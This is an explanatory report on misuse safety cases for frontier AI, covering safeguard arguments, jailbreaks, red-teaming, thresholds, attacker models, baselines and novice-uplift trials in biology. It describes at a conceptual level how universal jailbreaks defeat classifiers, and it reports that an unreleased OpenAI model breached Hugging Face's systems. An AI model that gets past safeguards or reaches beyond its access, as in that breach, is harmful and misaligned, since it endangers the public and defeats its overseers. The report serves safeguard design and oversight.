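# Safety cases for misuse safeguards on frontier AI models

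## What a misuse safety case has to show

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. Companies in the nuclear, aviation and autonomous-vehicle industries write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to put a system into service. An independent reviewer examines the argument, and a board or regulator then decides. Researchers, governments and AI companies have more recently begun adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A misuse safety case covers people who want a model's help to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. The developer argues that the model's safeguards keep the risk from these people below a stated level.

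Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following design rules for the product. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the developer chooses its own methods but must explain why the results are good enough. There is little empirical evidence that this works better. Practitioners mostly think it does, while critics say that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. The idea has still spread in AI. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that safety cases appear in leading developers' safety policies and in international research agendas.

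### Claim, argument and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account. They also say that a reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the developer has made a convincing case that it is safe.

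*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example of how to get from a broad safety claim to a test result. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which nobody can test directly. It breaks this into narrower claims, one for each way the model might help an attacker, and then replaces each with something measurable. For example, the claim that the model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities becomes the claim that it fails a particular set of vulnerability-finding tasks. These steps assume that the list of attack routes is complete and that the tasks resemble real attacks. The safety case includes these assumptions as explicit claims, along with "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Reviewers can then challenge these assumptions as well as the test results.

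### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's chance of causing harm, compared with a stated baseline such as the same person with a search engine. The unguarded model is the same model without misuse safeguards, and it answers every request.

The template by Goemans and colleagues sets out an inability argument, in which the developer shows that the model cannot help enough to matter, even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Experts work out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then design proxy tasks that the model would have to manage in order to help. They train the model specifically to do those tasks and show that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that the model will keep failing as users find better ways of working with it. Goemans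 and colleagues call this the simplest and best understood kind of argument, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it, explicitly or implicitly. Its great advantage is that it does not depend on how well attackers can evade safeguards, so even someone who stole a copy of the model would gain little.

In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the unguarded model could help with misuse, but argues that users cannot get that help, or can get it only with so much effort that the remaining risk is acceptable. The general literature on safety cases has no single category for this argument. Goemans and colleagues distinguish control arguments (the system cannot do something given the safeguards around it) from trustworthiness arguments (it could, but it consistently behaves well). Misuse safeguards draw on both, since they include filters outside the model that block its answers as well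 as the model's own trained behaviour of refusing.

A safeguard argument also needs different evidence from an inability argument. An inability argument relies on tests of a model that does not adapt to the test, while a safeguard argument depends on how well the safeguards hold up against people who adapt and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2024 that testers may put less effort into finding weaknesses than all users together will after release, in which case a good test result overstates the protection.

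Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out such an argument in full for a hypothetical developer. The developer first uses capability tests to confirm that the model without safeguards gives meaningful uplift. It then tries to show that the model with safeguards poses no more risk than a weaker model would without them. The example covers only models that the developer runs on its own servers and offers through an interface. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can no longer monitor users or cut them off, so it needs a different argument.

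### When the first argument gives way: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a developer moves from one argument to the other. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections for models that reach certain capability thresholds. The relevant threshold covered models able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For models that reached it, the policy required a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

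Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold that baseline protections were sufficient. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it switched on the stronger protections as a precaution and kept open the option of removing them if further tests were reassuring. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

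So the inability argument failed here without anyone proving the model dangerous. The burden is on the developer to show that the model cannot help, so an inconclusive test is enough to defeat the argument. Tests also tend to be inconclusive near a threshold, and Anthropic remarked that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer the model is to one. This happened at other companies too. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the expert review of the same name, major developers released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

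OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a similar document called a Safeguards Report. The report matches each identified route to severe harm with the safeguards against it and describes how well they work. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### The safeguards, and what it means to get past them

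A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a field, without a new effort for each. Anthropic expected someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make progress on a weapon. Such a person would gain little from a jailbreak that works on one question, but a universal one would be nearly as useful to them as a model without safeguards. Anthropic therefore said that its new protections did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single, commonly available facts.

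Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary in strictness. Clymer and colleagues, in their 2025 example safety case, reserve the term for an automatic or trivially easy procedure that produces the same answers as unrestricted access. Anthropic treats universality and answer quality as matters of degree, partly because many jailbreaks that get past safeguards also make the model's answers worse. When a developer reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, the reader needs to know which definition it used.

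To find weaknesses in the safeguards, measure them and fix them, the developer pays or rewards a red team to try to get past the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, groups safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous people off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the protection effective as attacks change.

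In refusal training, the oldest of the system safeguards, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Input and output classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems. One reads the user's prompt, another reads the answer as the model produces it, and either can block the exchange immediately. They have to run quickly and use little compute, and they sometimes block legitimate questions. Offline monitoring uses slower, more capable tools to review past conversations. It happens too late to stop the answers it finds, but it can reveal jailbreaks that the classifiers missed and show how often they miss them.

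A ban does little to stop an attacker who can open another account in a minute, so the developer also checks customers' identities, which makes returning harder and more conspicuous. Under trusted access, the developer can lift some restrictions for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, while still monitoring their use. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers would block. Trusted access allows this valuable work to continue, but it also makes the approved accounts attractive targets for theft.

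Bug bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks to the developer instead of posting them on forums or selling them on black markets. The developer can then patch the vulnerabilities. In one method that Anthropic describes, a language model generates many variations on a reported attack, and the developer trains a new classifier on them.

Misuse safeguards don't protect against theft of the model's weights, since a thief would have the model without the safeguards. The institute's principles don't cover weight theft, and Anthropic addresses it under a separate security standard. A misuse safety case therefore has to assume that the weights are secure or rely on a separate argument that they are.

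### The five steps of the AI Security Institute

The institute's principles take the form of a procedure. Each step leaves the developer with something on paper:

1. *State Safeguard Requirements.* The developer turns a rule for users into a requirement on the safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". The result is a statement of what the safeguards have to achieve, preferably with the attackers in view and the assumptions behind it.
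2. *Establish a Safeguards Plan.* This produces a description of all the safeguards the developer means to use in the released system. Some details are commercially sensitive, and not every reader needs to see them.
3. *Document Evidence of Sufficiency.* Here the developer assembles test results: red-team exercises, runs on fixed sets of prompts, automated attacks. Outsiders should gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
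4. *Establish a Plan for Regular Assessment.* Safeguards that hold on release day may fail when a new jailbreak appears, so the developer commits to testing them again and to improving the tests.
5. *Decide Whether the Evidence and Assessment Plan are Sufficient.* The last product is a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute would like third parties to criticise it and the public to see a version, redacted if necessary.

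Clymer and colleagues built their 2025 example on these steps, and they treat the fifth as the safety case proper. The procedure does not specify how demanding the requirement in the first step should be, so a company could set an easy target and still complete all five steps properly. Testing by the research organisation FAR.AI for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that defences varied widely by company and field, with some hardened and others broken quickly and cheaply. Including a classifier in the safeguards plan is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier works.

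### Why a list of blocked prompts is not enough

The easiest evidence to get about safeguards is a block rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get no answer. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, the classifiers intended for release blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.

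WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous questions, so Anthropic never expected to block all of it, and the lower figure is not a sign of failure. The higher figure does not establish near-perfect safety. About 30 of the 10,000 prompts (0.3%) got through, and an attacker can do little with them if they are scattered accidents. But the block rate would be the same if they all came from one technique that works on question after question, and anyone who knew that technique would have what they need. The set also contains only jailbreaks known when Anthropic compiled it, and the attackers who matter most will try others.

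Misuse risk depends on how many people try, how long they are willing to keep at it, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage follows if they do. A block rate doesn't measure these factors directly, because it counts prompts. Some results can still be interpreted without a calculation. Clymer and colleagues point out that if jailbreaking a model takes longer than its answers would save, experts can readily judge that the model is not much help. Results are harder to interpret when, say, evasion takes a determined person a few days and the project would take months. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* frames the difficulty as two questions: which measure of safeguards to use, and what value of it corresponds to a given level of risk.

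*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. It adds that current evaluations look mostly at safeguards on the model itself and do not address access controls and monitoring after release. A score from a set of test prompts doesn't measure either, because the test involves no users who could be monitored or banned.

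## Choosing the threshold, the attacker and the baseline

Before it collects evidence, a developer has to decide how much risk is too much (the threshold), who the safeguards have to stop (the attacker), and what to compare the model with (the baseline). Two companies that choose differently could run the same red-team exercise on the same model, get the same results, and still disagree about whether to release it. For example, one may only want to stop amateurs, while the other also worries about well-funded teams.

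### A number or a verbal test

Clymer and colleagues express the threshold as a number. Their hypothetical developer claims that the model, with its safeguards, causes no more than an amount T of large-scale harm in expectation, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. T might be a number of deaths per year or a sum of money. Companies' policies usually describe risk levels in words, so the developer first has to translate them into numbers. In the example, the developer can base T on the risk of the weaker model used for comparison. The company then doesn't have to decide from scratch how many expected deaths are tolerable, but if it was wrong to accept the weaker model, it repeats the mistake.

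An expected-harm threshold gives the same weight to a rare disaster and a frequent smaller harm if both cause the same expected number of deaths. An attack that would kill a million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year contributes 100 expected deaths a year, as much as an attack that is certain to kill 100 people every year. The illustrative objective that Buhl and colleagues proposed instead caps the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths at one in ten million. The million-death attack would exceed that cap a thousandfold, while the 100-death attack wouldn't count towards it. A company that cares mainly about catastrophes therefore has some reason to prefer a cap on probability, though it would still have to estimate very small probabilities, which is hard under either approach.

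Estimating risk as a number puts different protective measures on a common scale. Some measures, such as hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, or the damage if it does, without making the model harder to jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues point out that their calculation can show how much such measures lower the total risk. A purely verbal test would make it difficult to compare a better classifier with a better-defended power grid.

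### The tests in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all state their tests in words. Each company first sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do without safeguards. A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards, and the company applies a separate test to decide whether they are good enough. A misuse safety case has to show that the model passes this second test.

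The wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026). OpenAI's test of the safeguards comes from its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its plain description of the cyber threshold comes from *Path to Astra* (September 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

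| Framework | Capability threshold (shortened) | Test of the safeguards (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026, existing kinds of weapon | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Individuals and relatively small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026, novel weapons | Can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence now holds back the development of such weapons | Attackers, including well-resourced ones, do not become significantly more likely to cause this harm |
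| OpenAI, 15 April 2025, "Critical" cyber level | With suitable tools and access, discovers new vulnerabilities and turns them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, with no human directing it step by step | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google, 17 April 2026, CBRN | Gives attackers with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | The release increases the likelihood of harm only by an acceptable amount |
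| Google, 17 April 2026, cyber | Gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same |

Anthropic presents its tests as recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to keep passing the test for existing kinds of weapon but gives no guarantee, since attackers keep adapting. It does promise unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections or something at least as robust. The policy went further before version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, committing Anthropic to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

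OpenAI's position is changing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online post about the 2025 version, finds no stated level of assurance in it, meaning how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases. The test it describes is still verbal, since OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access.

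Google describes its capability thresholds in terms of expected harm, but makes the final decision by judgement. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models offer. It acknowledges that this involves "some level of subjective analysis". Since April 2026 it has also had a lower CBRN level for harm that is significant but not severe. Models at both levels need an assessment of the remaining risk, but only those at the higher level also need a safety case.

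Companies also consider benefits in these decisions. Google wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and Anthropic has to explain in its regular risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A company using a fixed T would have to consider the benefits when choosing T, before it knew how the model had performed.

### The dispute over numbers

The main objection to a numerical threshold is that nobody has the data to support it. Catastrophic misuse is rare, so a developer can't estimate its frequency from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of experts for inputs such as the number of attempts per year and the damage from a successful one. The risk estimate multiplies these inputs, so their errors multiply too. If reasonable estimates of attempts and of damage each differ by a factor of ten, the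 results can differ by a factor of a hundred. When T lies inside that range, whether the risk is below T depends on whose estimates the developer used.

Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. One remedy is to choose pessimistic values throughout, but they warn that this can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

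A verbal test doesn't remove the uncertainty, though. In a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. All of this uncertainty is about what the models can do, and doesn't yet include how many people would try to misuse them.

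Verbal tests are also hard to apply consistently across companies. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Two companies that both conclude that users are not "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe may mean different things.

The case for writing down numerical estimates seems stronger than the case for letting a single number decide whether to release a model. Explicit estimates let a reviewer see which assumption matters most and argue about it. If even the pessimistic estimates fall well below T, the calculation supports release. If the plausible range straddles T, someone has to make a judgement anyway. Anthropic may be moving towards this combination of explicit estimates and judgement. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says its new risk reports "quantify risk", although the policy sets no numerical limit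 on misuse risk.

### Who the safeguards have to stop

The attacker in the example safety case is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues also call this attacker a "lone wolf". Anthropic's threshold for existing kinds of weapon covers individuals or groups who know somewhat more, such as people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic gives no budget for them, but has described the ASL-3 protections as primarily about attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise". Google refers to attackers with low to medium resources, who may include better-funded ones.

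A well-resourced group is much harder to defend against. Anthropic gives the example of one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. Such a group might lack only one of the world's leading specialists, who may number a few hundred. The concern is that a model could take the specialist's place in developing a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

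Anthropic has changed its description of this attacker more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons, saying the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording focuses on whether the model can replace a leading specialist. These criteria differ because a model might save an expert team a great deal of time without being able to replace a specialist the team lacks.

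The novice is a good attacker to start with because novices are far more numerous than well-funded weapons programmes and have the most to gain from a model that explains things they don't know. Anthropic used a similar argument about numbers when it decided in May 2025 that its ASL-3 security standard need not cover sophisticated insiders. It was concerned about large numbers of users getting unguarded access, which a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause. The few employees who might be able to steal the model didn't change the risk much.

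But a developer can't restrict its safety case to novices simply because they are easier to stop. The outline by Clymer and colleagues includes a separate claim that the model cannot add risk except by helping novices along the chosen route. This claim rests on expert assessment of the capability tests. If those tests suggest that the model also helps trained specialists, the claim fails, however well the safeguards perform against novices.

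The same safeguards can be adequate against one attacker and nearly useless against another. Suppose someone offers a universal jailbreak on a black market for $100,000. A novice with $30,000 can't buy it. The developer in the example safety case wouldn't buy it either, because it buys black-market jailbreaks only when they cost less than a novice might conceivably spend, so the jailbreak stays on sale. A group with $5 million could buy it for 2% of its budget and share it among all its members. The jailbreak would therefore invalidate a safety case that covered the group, but not necessarily one limited to novices.

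Attackers differ in more than money. Account bans are less of an obstacle to an organisation whose members can each open an account. A trained team may also need fewer answers from the model. If the team lacks only one piece of knowledge, it might obtain that through a non-universal jailbreak, which Anthropic's 2025 protections did not aim to stop.

For novel weapons, Anthropic therefore recommends that developers meet a higher standard, under which even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Its own plan is less demanding, committing it to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses and to policy recommendations for detecting such threats early. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the unconditional commitment at the chemical and biological thresholds as maintaining at least ASL-3 protections. Anthropic may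 do more than this minimum, but applying protections designed for attackers of modest means to more topics is not evidence that they would stop well-resourced attackers.

### What to compare the model with

The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. Google defines its capability thresholds for misuse relative to a world without generative AI. This baseline stays the same from year to year and includes everything that AI adds. But the uplift measured for each new model then includes some harm that people could already cause with older ones. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that is already public, withdrawing the new one won't remove that part of the risk.

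A developer can also use the tools available in a particular year as the baseline. In a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The developer then asks whether a team in that world would have had to recruit a leading specialist. With a fixed year, testers don't have to imagine people working without the AI tools they already used by then, and later releases don't change the baseline. But over time, testers may find it harder to recreate how a capable person would have worked with 2023 tools.

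Clymer and colleagues describe the baseline as the existing level of risk if the developer does not release its assistant, but the formal version of their calculation uses the risk when "no AI assistant" is available. These are the same if only the developer has a capable model. Once competitors have released similar models, only the first baseline includes the risk from those models, so the two give different estimates of uplift.

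A market baseline compares a release with the models people can already use. Google uses a different baseline, a world without generative AI, to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, but it may consider the market when deciding whether the risk remaining after those safeguards is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

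The objection to a market baseline is that it allows accepted risk to rise with each release. Suppose every company accepts up to 10 additional expected deaths a year, and each new model adds 8 compared with the models before it. After five releases, AI adds 40 expected deaths a year compared with a world without it, even though every release passed. Against a fixed baseline, the second release would have failed because it brought the total to 16. Companies can also cite each other's models as the baseline, so the company with the weakest safeguards effectively sets the standard for the rest.

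The reply is that a safety measure should prevent harm, and withholding help that an attacker can get elsewhere prevents very little. If a comparable model is freely available without safeguards, an attacker who can't jailbreak the new model will use the other one. Strict safeguards on the new model would then inconvenience legitimate researchers for almost no benefit. This seems right for a single decision if the other model is about as capable at the specific harmful task, available to the same attackers, and just as easy to misuse. The other model also has to remain available and easy to misuse, so a company that points to a competitor's weak safeguards loses its argument when the competitor fixes them.

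The reply is weaker when the other model has safeguards too. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past one model's safeguards with a given amount of effort, and the same chance with a second model. If the chances are independent and the attacker can put that much effort into each model, the chance of getting past at least one is 9.75%. The second model nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success, even though it is no more capable and no less protected than the first. The same jailbreak often works on several models, so the real increase would be smaller, but the developer can't assume that it is zero.

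A company can report both comparisons, because a fixed baseline is better for tracking total risk over time and a market baseline is better for estimating what its own decision would change. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what other developers' models already do. If it relies on the market comparison while industry-wide risk is high, it has to explain how competitors' capabilities and safeguards compare with its own. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. These commitments make gradual increases in accepted risk easier to see, but don't prevent them.

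### From a broad harm to a specific pathway

Even with a threshold, an attacker and a baseline, "catastrophic misuse" is too broad to test. Threat modelling, which means working out who might cause the harm and how, narrows it down. In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, experts begin with a category such as offensive cyber operations. They use the results of capability tests to identify the most plausible pathway, such as writing a computer virus. They then write a representative set of harmful requests that someone following that pathway would make, and the red team tries to get the model to answer them.

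The experts also have to assume how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume nobody succeeds in less time. They also assume an attacker makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing important from making more. In their example, experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answered requests a day. At that rate, a two-week attempt involves up to 42 answers and a six-month attempt about 540. A jailbreak that works only a few times before the developer fixes it would give such an attacker far fewer answers than that.

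These assumptions can make the safeguards look better than they are. If a novice could use ten answers a day, a short-lived jailbreak would be more useful than the calculation suggests. The authors therefore say that the assumed number of requests should be an upper limit for the whole pathway. The two-week minimum carries a similar risk, because the definition of an attempt excludes an attacker who finishes in three days.

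Some harms don't fit this approach well. When there are many ways to cause harm, as with malware, no set of requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If the red team can't get help with that task, users probably can't get help with other harmful tasks, although the developer has to support this inference with experiments or expert judgement. Harms that take only a few requests or a few days are even more difficult, because the developer may not have time to notice a jailbreak and respond. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast-moving threats as an open problem.

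## Estimating what the model would add without safeguards

Safeguards can only prevent harm that the unguarded model would have made possible. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a weapons project with a search engine and a 7% chance with the unguarded model. Even perfect safeguards could only bring the 7% back down to 5%. The developer therefore has to estimate this difference, the unguarded model's uplift, before it can say how much its safeguards achieve.

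The remaining risk also depends on this estimate. Clymer and colleagues start with an attacker who has the unguarded model, then add the time the attacker would spend evading safeguards. If the developer underestimates what the attacker could do with the unguarded model, it will underestimate the remaining risk too, however carefully it tests the safeguards. An overestimate makes the remaining risk look too high, but it also makes the safeguards look more useful than they are.

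### Five kinds of evidence

Developers can draw on several kinds of evidence about uplift, and each has different gaps.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | How well the model answers questions written by experts | Whether a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to act on a right one |
| Expert probing | How specialists rate the model's help across a whole project | How people would do without the model, and how much a less expert user would get from it |
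| Controlled trial on a screen or on paper | How much better people answer questions or write plans with the model | Manual skill, materials, and whether the plan would work |
| Trial in a physical laboratory | How many people complete practical work with and without the model | Getting the materials and equipment, and usually the newest models |
| Expert survey | What experts expect where nobody can run a test | Any direct observation, so the experts may all make the same mistake |

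Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221.

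Scores like these are hard to translate into uplift. On a longer virology planning task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.81 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn marks, and did not consider it a real loss of ability. Writing style could presumably raise a score too, so a developer has to read the answers as well as score them.

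### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

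The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

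The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 people without (6.6%). If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher rate, at 7.8%.

A result that two people could reverse can't show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models was 6.6%, that range corresponds to about 1 to 13 of 77 people finishing with models. The researchers also calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect an effect only 36% of the time if models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and 73% of the time if they tripled the odds.

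The result doesn't show serious uplift either, and it makes the largest effects unlikely. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 people.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes a modest reduction in success, no effect, and more than a doubling. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one registered beforehand.

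The estimate is also for one task, while an attacker has to complete a whole project. If a project had three independent steps and an AI model multiplied the chance of completing each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). The statistical model shows no such compounding. Its estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, though the interval is also wide, from 0.69 to 2.35.

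The models seem to have helped most with getting started. Of the 77 people with models, 53 completed the cell-growing task, compared with 42 of the 76 without, and those with models finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. Counting only finished projects would miss this progress. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish in sixteen, but the trial was too short to test this.

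The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. These extra requirements would lower an attacker's chances with or without a model. Their effect on the ratio is harder to predict, because a model might help more with buying equipment than with handling it.

Earlier hands-on studies provide little evidence to compare with this one. According to Hong and colleagues, those studies, including work by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, had at most ten participants or were brief. In a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. The study was too small to give statistically significant results.

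### Larger gains on a screen

Models of the same generation helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them. Novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with access to models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

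Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose from about 5:95 to about 17:83. The chance of success rose from about 5% to about 17%, a factor of about 3.4. A developer who multiplied the original 5% by 4.16 would get about 21% and overstate the uplift.

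On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 0.277, while experts without them scored 0.222. On a long virology design task, novices scored no better with models (0.534) than without them (0.582). The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

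The participants and tasks differed too much from those in the laboratory trial for a clean comparison. Still, the simplest explanation for the gap is that practical work takes skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. For biological weapons, success on computer-based tasks is therefore weak evidence of success in a laboratory. The problem should be smaller for cyberattacks, which are also carried out on a computer.

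### Unguarded Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and to materially improve their chances of success. It still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, because the model couldn't replace most kinds of world-class expertise. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace such expertise in a few areas.

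The strongest piece of evidence came from an exercise in which six pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each pair consisted of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

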